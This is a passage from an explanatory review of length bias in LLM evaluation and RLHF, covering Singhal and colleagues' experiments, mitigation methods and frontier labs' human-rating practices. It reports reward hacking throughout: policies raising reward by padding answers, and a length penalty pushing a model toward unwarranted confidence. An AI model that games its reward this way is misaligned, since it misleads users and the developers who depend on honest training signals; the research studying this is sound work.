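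Arena-Hard's judge prompt also includes an instruction that answers be "clear and not verbose or excessive", according to the copy in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026). If the 2024 judge had the same instruction, the detailed answers gained nine points despite it.

When LMSYS (2024) adjusts Chatbot Arena's votes for length, it divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for more between short answers than between long ones. *WildBench* (2024), which uses difficult requests from real users, lets readers of its leaderboard set their own length penalty.

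In 2025 and 2026, researchers often reported raw and corrected scores side by side. The correction can change the conclusion of a training study. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most of the alignment methods raised a small model's raw AlpacaEval win rate, but many lowered the corrected one. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used the length adjustment built into the second version of Arena-Hard to compare reinforcement learning methods that produce answers of very different lengths.

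*AdaDPO* (2026), a study of a variant of DPO, reports corrected win rates above the raw ones in 31 of 32 training runs and treats this as a sign that the models aren't exploiting length. This is only a rough guide, because GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers are long and any model that writes shorter ones will tend to gain from the correction.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends the regression to several biases at once, adjusting MT-Bench ratings for answer order, length and whether the judge and the model come from the same company. It estimates a positive effect of length (0.163, 95% confidence interval 0.058 to 0.268) and a tendency for GPT-4 to favor OpenAI's models. It interprets the length effect as a preference unrelated to quality. This interpretation again depends on the assumption that Xu and colleagues questioned.

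The correction makes little difference when the task limits length. In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), the corrected and raw win rates were within one or two points of each other, as we might expect when every model translates the same text.

The regression also can't identify which verdicts were wrong. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that the regression adjusts the overall win rate and leaves every individual verdict unchanged. This is fine for a leaderboard, but it doesn't help a developer who uses the judge's verdicts as preference data, because the model being trained still learns from any length bias they contain.

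## Training experiments: how much of the gain was length

A length correction estimates, after training, how much of a model's score came from length. Researchers can test this more directly by changing the training reward, either removing length from it or rewarding only length, and comparing the results with ordinary RLHF. The main experiments of this kind are in *A Long Way to Go*, which Singhal and colleagues posted in October 2023 and revised in July 2024.

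They ran RLHF on three public sets of preference data:

- WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, averaging 169 tokens, with labels from people.
- Stack has answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. Singhal and colleagues used 100,000 pairs, averaging 236 tokens.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, averaging 45 tokens. A language model wrote both replies, and an added instruction, such as one to be unhelpful, made one of them worse.

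For each set, they trained a reward model based on LLaMA 7B, then ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps from a publicly available SFT model. A run took about 16 hours on two GPUs, which a university group could afford. They tested each model on 500 new prompts and used AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators to judge the responses.

By the usual standard, RLHF worked on all three datasets. The panel preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time on WebGPT and Stack, and 63% of the time on RLCD. The answers also grew from 203 tokens to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, though less than on WebGPT. The limit was about 256 tokens, so nearly all the Stack answers must have reached it, finished or not. One of the printed examples, about how men and women speak Korean, breaks off mid-sentence.

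### Reward gains at equal length

The reward models gave longer answers higher scores, so PPO could raise the reward just by making answers longer. To see how much the reward rose for other reasons, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the two models' average rewards within each bucket. The non-length reward gain (NRG) is the weighted average of these differences:

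NRG = sum over buckets of (n / N) × (average PPO reward − average SFT reward)

Here n is the number of answers from both models in the bucket, and N is the total number of answers. In the first version of the paper, Singhal and colleagues called this the weighted reward gain.

Suppose each model answers 100 prompts and all the answers fall into two buckets:

| Length | SFT answers | Average SFT reward | PPO answers | Average PPO reward |
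|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 tokens | 90 | 0.0 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 180–199 tokens | 10 | 1.0 | 70 | 1.1 |

The SFT model's average reward is 0.10 and the PPO model's is 0.83, a gain of 0.73. Within the short bucket the gain is 0.2, and within the long one it is 0.1. The short bucket holds 120 of the 200 answers and the long one 80, so NRG is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16, or 22% of the total gain. The other 78% comes from PPO moving answers into the long bucket, where rewards are about one point higher.

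These are the results for the three datasets, with the ordinary KL penalty and with one three times as strong:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gain, ordinary penalty | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| NRG, ordinary penalty | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| NRG as share of gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Reward gain, stronger penalty | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| NRG, stronger penalty | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
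| NRG as share of gain | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, the gain was 0.82 overall but only 0.02 among answers of equal length. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the new answer about 69% of the time with a gain of 0.82 and 50.5% of the time with a gain of 0.02.

The 2% is a shaky estimate, because few of the SFT model's answers were as long as a typical PPO answer, which left little to compare. Singhal and colleagues added the runs with the stronger penalty for this reason. In those runs, the WebGPT answers averaged 120 tokens, much closer to the SFT model's 100, and NRG's share of the gain rose to 15%. But this was mainly because the total gain fell by three quarters, and the non-length gain was tiny in both runs.

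Length seems to explain much less of the gain on Stack, but Singhal and colleagues point out that the SFT answers there were already close to the length limit, so PPO couldn't gain much by lengthening them. They also thought that technical questions might depend more on features other than length.

NRG measures only the reward model's scores, which may differ from what people think of the answers. It also counts any improvement that tends to come with longer answers as an effect of length. If PPO teaches a model to give reasons that take 50 words, most of the resulting gain will appear as a move to a longer bucket.

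In the printed WebGPT examples, the extra length is sometimes useful and sometimes not. One question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet could separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chose iron and aluminum nails, then explained why the other options would fail. Another question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO model gave a worse answer, a paragraph about discomfort, safety and medical conditions that attributed it mostly to "choice and comfort".

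### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5 and one of 156 tokens scores 1. Answers longer than the target score lower. PPO on WebGPT also limited answers to 156 tokens during training, so the reward there only rose with length.

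They ran PPO on this reward with and without the usual KL penalty. They also tried a method without reinforcement learning, sampling eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest. Each cell in the table gives the average length in tokens, then the win rate against the SFT model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 50% | 203, 50% | 59, 50% |
| PPO with the learned reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
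| PPO with the length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the small differences could be due to chance. The learned reward models might still have been a few points better, but the panel detected no benefit from the preference labels, even on Stack, which had 100,000 of them.

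On Stack, the wins may have come from length. Every method that lengthened answers to about 250 tokens, including picking the longest of eight, won 57% to 59% of the time. Oddly, the role of length as measured by NRG was smallest on Stack. The two results can differ because NRG uses the reward model's scores and the win rates come from the panel.

The length-only training must have changed something besides length. On WebGPT, the length-only model won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, only 18 more than the SFT model's and about half as many as ordinary PPO's. The longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. On RLCD, too, the longest of eight was longer than the PPO models' answers and did much worse.

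Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Without it, a model can lengthen its answers with repetition or nonsense, which the SFT model would rarely write. The penalty favors long answers that the SFT model might plausibly give, and these tend to be more descriptive. The results without the penalty fit this explanation. On RLCD, for example, answers grew to 163 tokens and the win rate fell to 51%.

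The explanation is incomplete, because the longest of eight answers also comes from the SFT model and should be just as plausible. Perhaps the longest sample often rambles, whereas PPO lengthens answers more evenly. The study doesn't test this.

A judge that favors length would also overrate the length-only model. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may have this bias and give more weight to their other measures. So the experiment can't establish that the length-only models were better than the SFT models. It does show that a model trained on a reward that doesn't depend on the question can pass the usual test of RLHF, which makes a 58% win rate hard to interpret.

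### How the bias gets into the reward model

The preference labels favor longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would match 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, 59.6% of the Stack labels and 63.1% of the RLCD labels.

The reward models' scores followed length much more closely. Singhal and colleagues had the SFT model write eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Squaring these shows that length can account for 30% to 52% of the variation in scores. WebGPT had the least biased labels, but its reward model depended most on length.

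It seems to have been hard to learn much besides length from WebGPT's labels. The reward model trained on them predicted the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time on pairs outside its training data, compared with 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. The length rule alone is right 55.7% of the time, so its lead over guessing is about half the model's.

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data and tracked each pair to see what the models were learning. They defined a model's confidence on a pair as the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Confidence stayed near zero throughout training on most pairs, so the models had learned little from them. On the pairs with high confidence, the preferred answer was nearly always the longer one. When a model scored the rejected answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one.

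This suggests how a mild imbalance in the labels becomes a strong bias. A 7-billion-parameter model struggles to learn from noisy labels whether an answer is accurate or well reasoned, but it can easily detect length, which predicts the label correctly slightly more often than not. A larger reward model, based on Llama 2 13B, was only a little more accurate, so scale alone didn't solve the problem, at least over this small range.

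The bias depends on what the labels reward. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's labels for harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest reply. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and PPO didn't make the answers longer.

### Trying to prevent the length increase

If length is only a side effect of RLHF, it should be possible to hold length down and keep the improvement. Singhal and colleagues tried this with four changes to PPO:

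- Reward scaling subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps rewards in a steady range.
- The stronger KL penalty is three times the usual one.
- Leaving out long answers means replacing any answer over a threshold with another from the same batch, so that PPO never learns from it.
- The length penalty lowers the reward as the answer gets longer.

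They also made three changes to the reward model's training. Length balancing removes pairs until the preferred answer is longer by any given amount as often as it is shorter by that amount. Random pairing adds examples in which an answer to the question asked, even a rejected one, is preferred to a good answer to a different question. Confidence filtering keeps only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

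The table gives the average length in tokens, then the win rate against ordinary PPO, where 50% means the modified version did as well as ordinary PPO. A dash means the paper gives no result, usually because PPO failed to raise the reward.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
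| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Leaving out long answers | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Length balancing | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Random pairing | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Confidence filtering | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

On WebGPT, much of the extra length evidently added nothing, since reward scaling made answers 44% shorter than ordinary PPO's and the panel judged them about as good. The shorter answers got lower reward (−0.05 against 0.25), so ordinary PPO had been getting higher reward for length that the panel didn't value, even though the panel may itself be biased toward longer answers.

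Length balancing on Stack gave the most encouraging result in the study. The length-balanced model's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the length-balanced model would beat the SFT model about 65% of the time. A judge's bias toward length can't explain the wins over ordinary PPO, because it would have favored ordinary PPO's longer answers. Ordinary PPO may have been a weak opponent on Stack, since its answers often hit the length limit, but the length-balanced model's estimated lead over the SFT model is still larger than ordinary PPO's.

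The balanced reward model on Stack was also less accurate than the ordinary one, at 61.9% compared with 70%. The labels still favored longer answers, so ignoring length lowered the model's accuracy. A group building open models that chose between the two on accuracy would have picked the ordinary one, which produced longer and less preferred answers.

Balancing failed on the other datasets. On WebGPT, it cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the labels no longer favored longer answers. Random pairing reduced the correlation more consistently, to between 0.35 and 0.43 on every dataset, without making the reward model less accurate. But the models trained with it still wrote longer answers than the SFT model, and on RLCD the panel preferred ordinary PPO.

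No method worked on all three datasets. Most still lengthened the answers, and the changes to PPO always lowered the reward. The two that acted most directly on length, the penalty and the threshold, often stopped PPO from improving the reward at all. When Singhal and colleagues repeated the bucket analysis on the PPO changes, they found the same dependence on length. They concluded that the problem was mainly in the reward models, not in PPO.

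DPO also lengthened answers on the same data, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack, and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

### Later methods

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023), from the same month as the first version of Singhal and colleagues' paper, treats length as a confounder that distorts what the reward model learns about people's preferences. Much of the later work has tried to separate length from quality in the reward.

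*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Their sum is trained to predict people's preferences, while extra loss terms push the length output to follow the answer's length and the quality output to be uncorrelated with it. PPO then uses only the quality output. The correlation between reward and length fell to almost zero, and accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

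The new reward model still favored longer answers. When people had preferred the shorter answer, it agreed with them 45.4% of the time, which is better than an ordinary reward model's 39.3% but still worse than guessing. When people had preferred the longer answer, it agreed 82.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the ordinary model. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, which implies that the new model chose it about 73% of the time and the ordinary one about 78%. The new model can have this preference despite zero correlation with length because training calculates the correlation over answers to many different prompts, not between two answers to the same prompt.

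Chen and colleagues trained many versions of each model and compared the best ones at each length. GPT-4 preferred the models trained with *ODIN* once answers averaged 210 tokens or more. Eight college students compared models at three matched lengths and also preferred the *ODIN* models. This is good evidence that a less biased reward gives better training, although the students didn't compare either kind of RLHF model with the SFT model. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, hardly changed from the SFT model's 49.8%.

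Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In their dialogue data, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, but the trained model's answers were about twice as long as either.

The explanation appears to be that the bias gets worse on text unlike the training data. In DPO, the ratio of the DPO model's probability for an answer to the SFT model's acts as an implicit reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the DPO model wrote. Checking the reward on the preference data would therefore have missed the problem.

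Park and colleagues fixed this by adding one term to DPO's objective. For each pair, training increases

log σ(β · [log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer] + α · [length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer])

where σ is the logistic function, each log-ratio compares the new model's probability for the answer with the SFT model's, and α sets the strength of the correction. At the start of training, the two models are identical and the log-ratios are zero. With α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer has σ(1) = 0.73, so the objective treats the preference as already mostly explained and the pair has little effect. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, σ(−1) = 0.27 and the pair has 2.7 times as much effect. Training thus learns most from the cases where people preferred the shorter answer.

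At matched lengths, the corrected models improved on ordinary DPO's win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. On dialogue, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice the SFT model's length, and then stopped improving. With the correction, the win rate rose steadily for two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long. If open groups relied on win rates and stopped training at the first peak, they may have missed some real improvement because of length bias.

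*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly found that a different change to DPO made answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance, especially on reasoning.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) corrected reward scores without changing the reward model. They estimated the average reward for answers of each length and subtracted it, which took 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to about 0.02. Combined with a simple length penalty, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, by an average of 3.11 points.

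They also used the corrected scores as preference labels for DPO. In one setup, DPO with the original scores raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 23.9% to 41.0%. With a simple length penalty the win rate reached 48.4%, and with the corrected scores 50.5%. The biased scores still produced a 17-point gain after adjustment for length, so by this measure most of the improvement did not come from length. However, the win rate was 9.5 points lower than with the corrected scores.

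This kind of correction assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) questions that assumption, since people often prefer thorough answers and sometimes ask for long ones. A reward that is uncorrelated with length may therefore also be wrong.

Two methods from 2026 use training examples that separate content from length. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, trained the reward model on pairs with similar content at different lengths and pairs with different content at similar lengths. The resulting chatbots wrote more concise answers. Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, taught the reward model to distinguish the content people prefer from the length a prompt asks for. The method improved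 both RLHF and DPO without treating all long answers as suspect.

Length inflation remains common when developers don't correct for it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) used GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3 8B's answers on Arena-Hard from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a reward rescaled to discourage length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. An automatic judge gave these scores, but extra length can't explain the gain, because answers were only seven tokens longer on average.

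### What happens when the length bias is gone

Two studies from 2026, by overlapping teams at Stanford, show that length bias is harder to remove than these results suggest. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available. For each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, a model wrote an incorrect answer, a correct answer of about the same length (171 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

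All five models failed this test. An older one usually picked the correct answer when it was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for verbosity, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by removing the direction in the models' internal activations that separates padded answers from concise ones. This didn't make the models less accurate.

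Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting length can make a chatbot worse in other ways. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170 and the MMLU score didn't change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without multiple-choice options, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence in an answer became less predictive of whether the answer was right. Runs without the penalty had none of these problems, so the penalty caused them, not RLHF itself.

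The likely reason is that admitting uncertainty takes extra words and reward models already tend to score it poorly, so a length penalty further discourages it. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because training shifts from exploiting one flaw in the reward to exploiting a related one.

They also retested the calibration method of Huang and colleagues on five reward models. The correlation between length and reward across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037, much as in the original study. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now favored shorter ones on AlpacaEval, and in three of them this bias was larger than their original one. Using the calibrated scores to pick the best of several answers raised the length-controlled win rate for two of the reward models and lowered it for two. The correlation across all prompts was the wrong measure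 to check because training compares answers to the same prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases of this kind and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it worked without side effects. To meet their demanding standard, developers would have to train a model on the corrected reward, measure whether its answers improved, and check that other features, such as confidence and flattery, hadn't shifted. Developers of 12 of the methods reported better results after training, and those gains may well be real. But none of the developers of the 30 methods had checked whether the trained model sounded more confident than before.

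## Human evaluation inside the frontier labs

Most of the training experiments in the previous section relied on automatic judges to decide whether a model had improved. The frontier labs had been paying people to make these judgments since before ChatGPT, and four of their papers describe the work in detail. At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues later built InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's work on a general assistant, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's chat models.

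| | Raters | Test material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors with paid training | Reddit posts and news articles | 73% between labelers and researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 screened contractors, plus a second group who supplied no training data | Prompts from OpenAI's customers | 73% within the first group, 77% within the second |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Conversations that the crowdworkers started | 63% between crowdworkers and researchers |
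| *Llama 2* | Three annotators per pair of answers | More than 4,000 prompts | Gwet's AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 |

Gwet's AC2 corrects for chance, like kappa, and gives partial credit when raters choose neighboring points on a scale. The four figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the labs, but none is far above what open groups got from crowdworkers. The labs' advantages came mostly from how they used their raters.

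### Training the raters

OpenAI developed its method in response to a failure in its 2019 study of RLHF. Labelers favored summaries that copied from the original text, and the model learned to copy. The researchers thought the results were fairly poor, although the labelers had thought they were good.

For the next study, Stiennon and colleagues began by comparing many summaries themselves and discussing disagreements with a few hired labelers. They then wrote instructions and recruited a larger group through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies. New labelers went through paid training, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and continued to dismiss the weakest.

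The work was slower than most crowdwork. Before seeing a post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeler then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the labelers. Labelers earned an hourly wage, whereas AlpacaFarm paid its crowdworkers a fixed amount per comparison, which gave them a reason to hurry. The labelers could also raise hard cases in a chat room, at office hours and on video calls.

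On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best on the easiest. Researchers who discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time, so discussion could apparently settle much of the disagreement.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors with a screening test. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about 75% of the time or more, both on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers. The researchers also looked for an average score of 6 out of 7 on candidates' answers to delicate prompts. The AlpacaFarm team set a similar bar of 70% for agreement, so screening was not the main difference between the two projects. OpenAI's contractors did the task full time, and the researchers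 answered their questions throughout the project.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recruited most of their workers on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that AlpacaFarm used. They selected workers based on the quality and variety of their writing, expecting good writers to be good judges, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. They later found that workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. So one of the best-known lab results came from raters who were probably no better than AlpacaFarm's.

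### A length adjustment in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues limited the effect of length from the start. They kept only Reddit posts whose authors had written a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, and their models' summaries had to stay under 48 tokens. Within that limit, the RLHF models learned to write longer summaries than the posts' authors had, because labelers preferred longer ones.

To measure how much this mattered, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It had two inputs: which model wrote each summary, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. In effect,

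P(A preferred to B) = logistic(score of A − score of B + c · log(length of A / length of B))

where each model has one score and c measures how strongly the labelers favored length. As in AlpacaEval's later correction, setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled preference.

Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after an adjustment for length. Length explained about a third of the RLHF model's advantage over a supervised model of the same size. The RLHF model also beat the supervised one at every length the researchers plotted.

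Like AlpacaEval's regression, this one can remove some real differences in quality along with the effect of length. The 48-token limit also left little room for padding, so the result doesn't show how much of a chatbot's gain would remain after adjusting for length when its answers grow from 100 tokens to 230.

An adjustment can also depend on which model is used to estimate the effect of length. When the same two models summarized news articles, the RLHF model's summaries averaged 175 characters and a rating of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 127 characters and 4.41 for the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that 100 extra characters raised the RLHF model's rating by 0.87 and the supervised model's by 0.38. Length accounts for about a fifth of the rating gap under the supervised model's estimate and half under the RLHF model's.

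The researchers also found that their reward model favored length more than people did. Some labelers edited summaries to improve them, and others compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made a summary longer, the reward model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time and people preferred it 88.6% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version 66.0% of the time and people preferred it 76.2% of the time.

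### Customers' prompts and new raters

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts written by its customers. It took at most 200 prompts from each customer and kept customers whose prompts it had used in training out of the test set. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, by contrast, were public and fixed, so developers could tune their models to them.

In the main test, labelers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which probably put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results barely changed.

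The labelers who supplied the preference data also judged the finished models, which made the evaluation partly circular. To address this, OpenAI hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. AlpacaFarm had the same problem with its automatic panel.

This is good evidence that InstructGPT had learned more than the tastes of 40 people. It is weaker evidence against length bias, since a preference for longer answers that most people share would show up in both groups. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged limits in whom their labelers represented. The labelers were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, 75% of those who answered a survey were under 35, and they judged answers to requests that other people had written.

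In the Tülu study, GPT-4 gave the lowest win rate to the model trained on Flan V2's short answers. InstructGPT's trained labelers, whose instructions discouraged rambling, had reached much the same conclusion about a GPT-3 model that OpenAI fine-tuned on the earlier FLAN collection. They rated the FLAN model slightly below OpenAI's own SFT model and preferred InstructGPT to it 78% of the time.

### Comparing successive models

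Anthropic evaluated its models while collecting training data. A crowdworker chatted with the assistant, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the better one. The replies could come from two different models, so the same choices could train a reward model and show which assistant people preferred. Bai and colleagues converted the win rates into Elo ratings.

For about five weeks, they trained new reward and RLHF models roughly every week, then had the crowdworkers talk to the new models. They often ran several versions at once to keep the conversations varied and to compare the versions directly. This phase added 22,000 comparisons to the 96,000 on helpfulness they already had.

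To test whether the fresh data helped, they trained two models with identical settings on datasets of equal size. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons from the first phase, and the other had about 15,000 from each of three phases. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on data from all three phases. Open groups in 2023 mostly trained on fixed public datasets, so their reward models often scored answers unlike any in their training data.

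Human ratings also showed that the assistants' Elo scores rose during RLHF, but not as the reward model's scores predicted. Bai and colleagues traced much of the mismatch to a change in the kind of answers the reward model had to score.

They also developed a check that needs no new human ratings. They split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, ran RLHF with one and scored the answers with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. An open group could easily run this test to catch a model exploiting quirks of one reward model. But the test would probably miss length bias, because both halves of the data come from the same raters.

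Comparisons over time are only meaningful if the raters' standards stay the same. In most batches of work, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare summaries from the same supervised model with human-written ones. The labelers' preference stayed roughly constant, so their standards probably hadn't drifted. Anthropic's pool of workers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues warned that the pool's quality had probably improved, which complicates their comparison of early and late models.

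### Recording what went wrong

A win rate doesn't show why labelers preferred an answer. OpenAI's labelers rated each InstructGPT answer from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the right instruction, invented facts or gave harmful advice.

On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarizing, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was also better at following explicit limits, such as a request for no more than two paragraphs. Most other problems were too rare for a useful comparison.

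These results are harder to explain by length than a win rate is, because a longer answer has more room for invented facts and is more likely to break a two-paragraph limit. But the comparison is between InstructGPT and GPT-3, so supervised fine-tuning may account for part of the improvement.

Stiennon and colleagues were surprised that labelers rated the first three sentences of news articles higher (6.23 out of 7) than the published human-written summaries (5.54), and they read individual cases to investigate. The first three sentences were about 50% longer, and a regression estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at the summaries' length. Length therefore explained most of the gap, but the first three sentences still rated slightly higher after the adjustment.

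The researchers then looked at 143 comparisons and found 20 in which labelers had favored the opening sentences by at least three points. In 13 of these, the human summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10, the summary included information that wasn't in the article. The labelers' choices were reasonable, and the human summaries were a poor standard. Hugging Face had no human ratings to help it investigate its own odd result for human-written answers.

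### Length and style in the labs' own results

Using human raters did not remove these biases from the labs' evaluations. Except in the summarization study, the main results in these papers are preference rates with no adjustment for length.

To discourage long answers, OpenAI told labelers in the final InstructGPT evaluation that a helpful answer is not overly long or rambling and doesn't repeat the question. Vicuna's prompt for GPT-4 encouraged detail instead.

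Even so, InstructGPT sometimes gave long, evasive answers to simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, listed the factors involved, and only then suggested that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to favor such answers too strongly because they had told labelers to reward admissions of uncertainty.

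Anthropic told its crowdworkers to reward honest answers, but Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers with broken web links, although checking a link takes seconds.

The reward model trained on their choices had a similar weakness. In one test, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In the first reply, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The second is a confident explanation several sentences long, but it gives the number of electors as 270 (there are 538) and the minimum needed to win as 250 (it is 270). The reward model strongly preferred the second reply. Some users might too, since much of the explanation is right, but anyone who trusted the numbers would be misinformed.

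Meta's researchers found that on some factual questions that Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT both answered correctly, annotators chose Llama 2-Chat's answer for its style. The researchers warned that the results on factual questions didn't measure how often either model invented facts.

They also plotted Llama 2-Chat's win rate against the combined length of the prompt and the answer, and saw no trend. This doesn't rule out length bias, which is a tendency to prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt. A judge that always picked the longer answer could produce a flat line if Llama 2-Chat's answers were longer than ChatGPT's equally often at every combined length.

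Answers seem to have grown longer at Meta too. The average answer in the Llama 2 preference data rose from 159 tokens in the first weekly batch to 259 in the fourteenth. Meta's annotators were writing harder prompts by then, which probably explains some of the increase, but the answers also came from successive RLHF models. Without a length-adjusted comparison, we can't tell how much of the progress between versions came from longer answers.

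### Reward models between human evaluations

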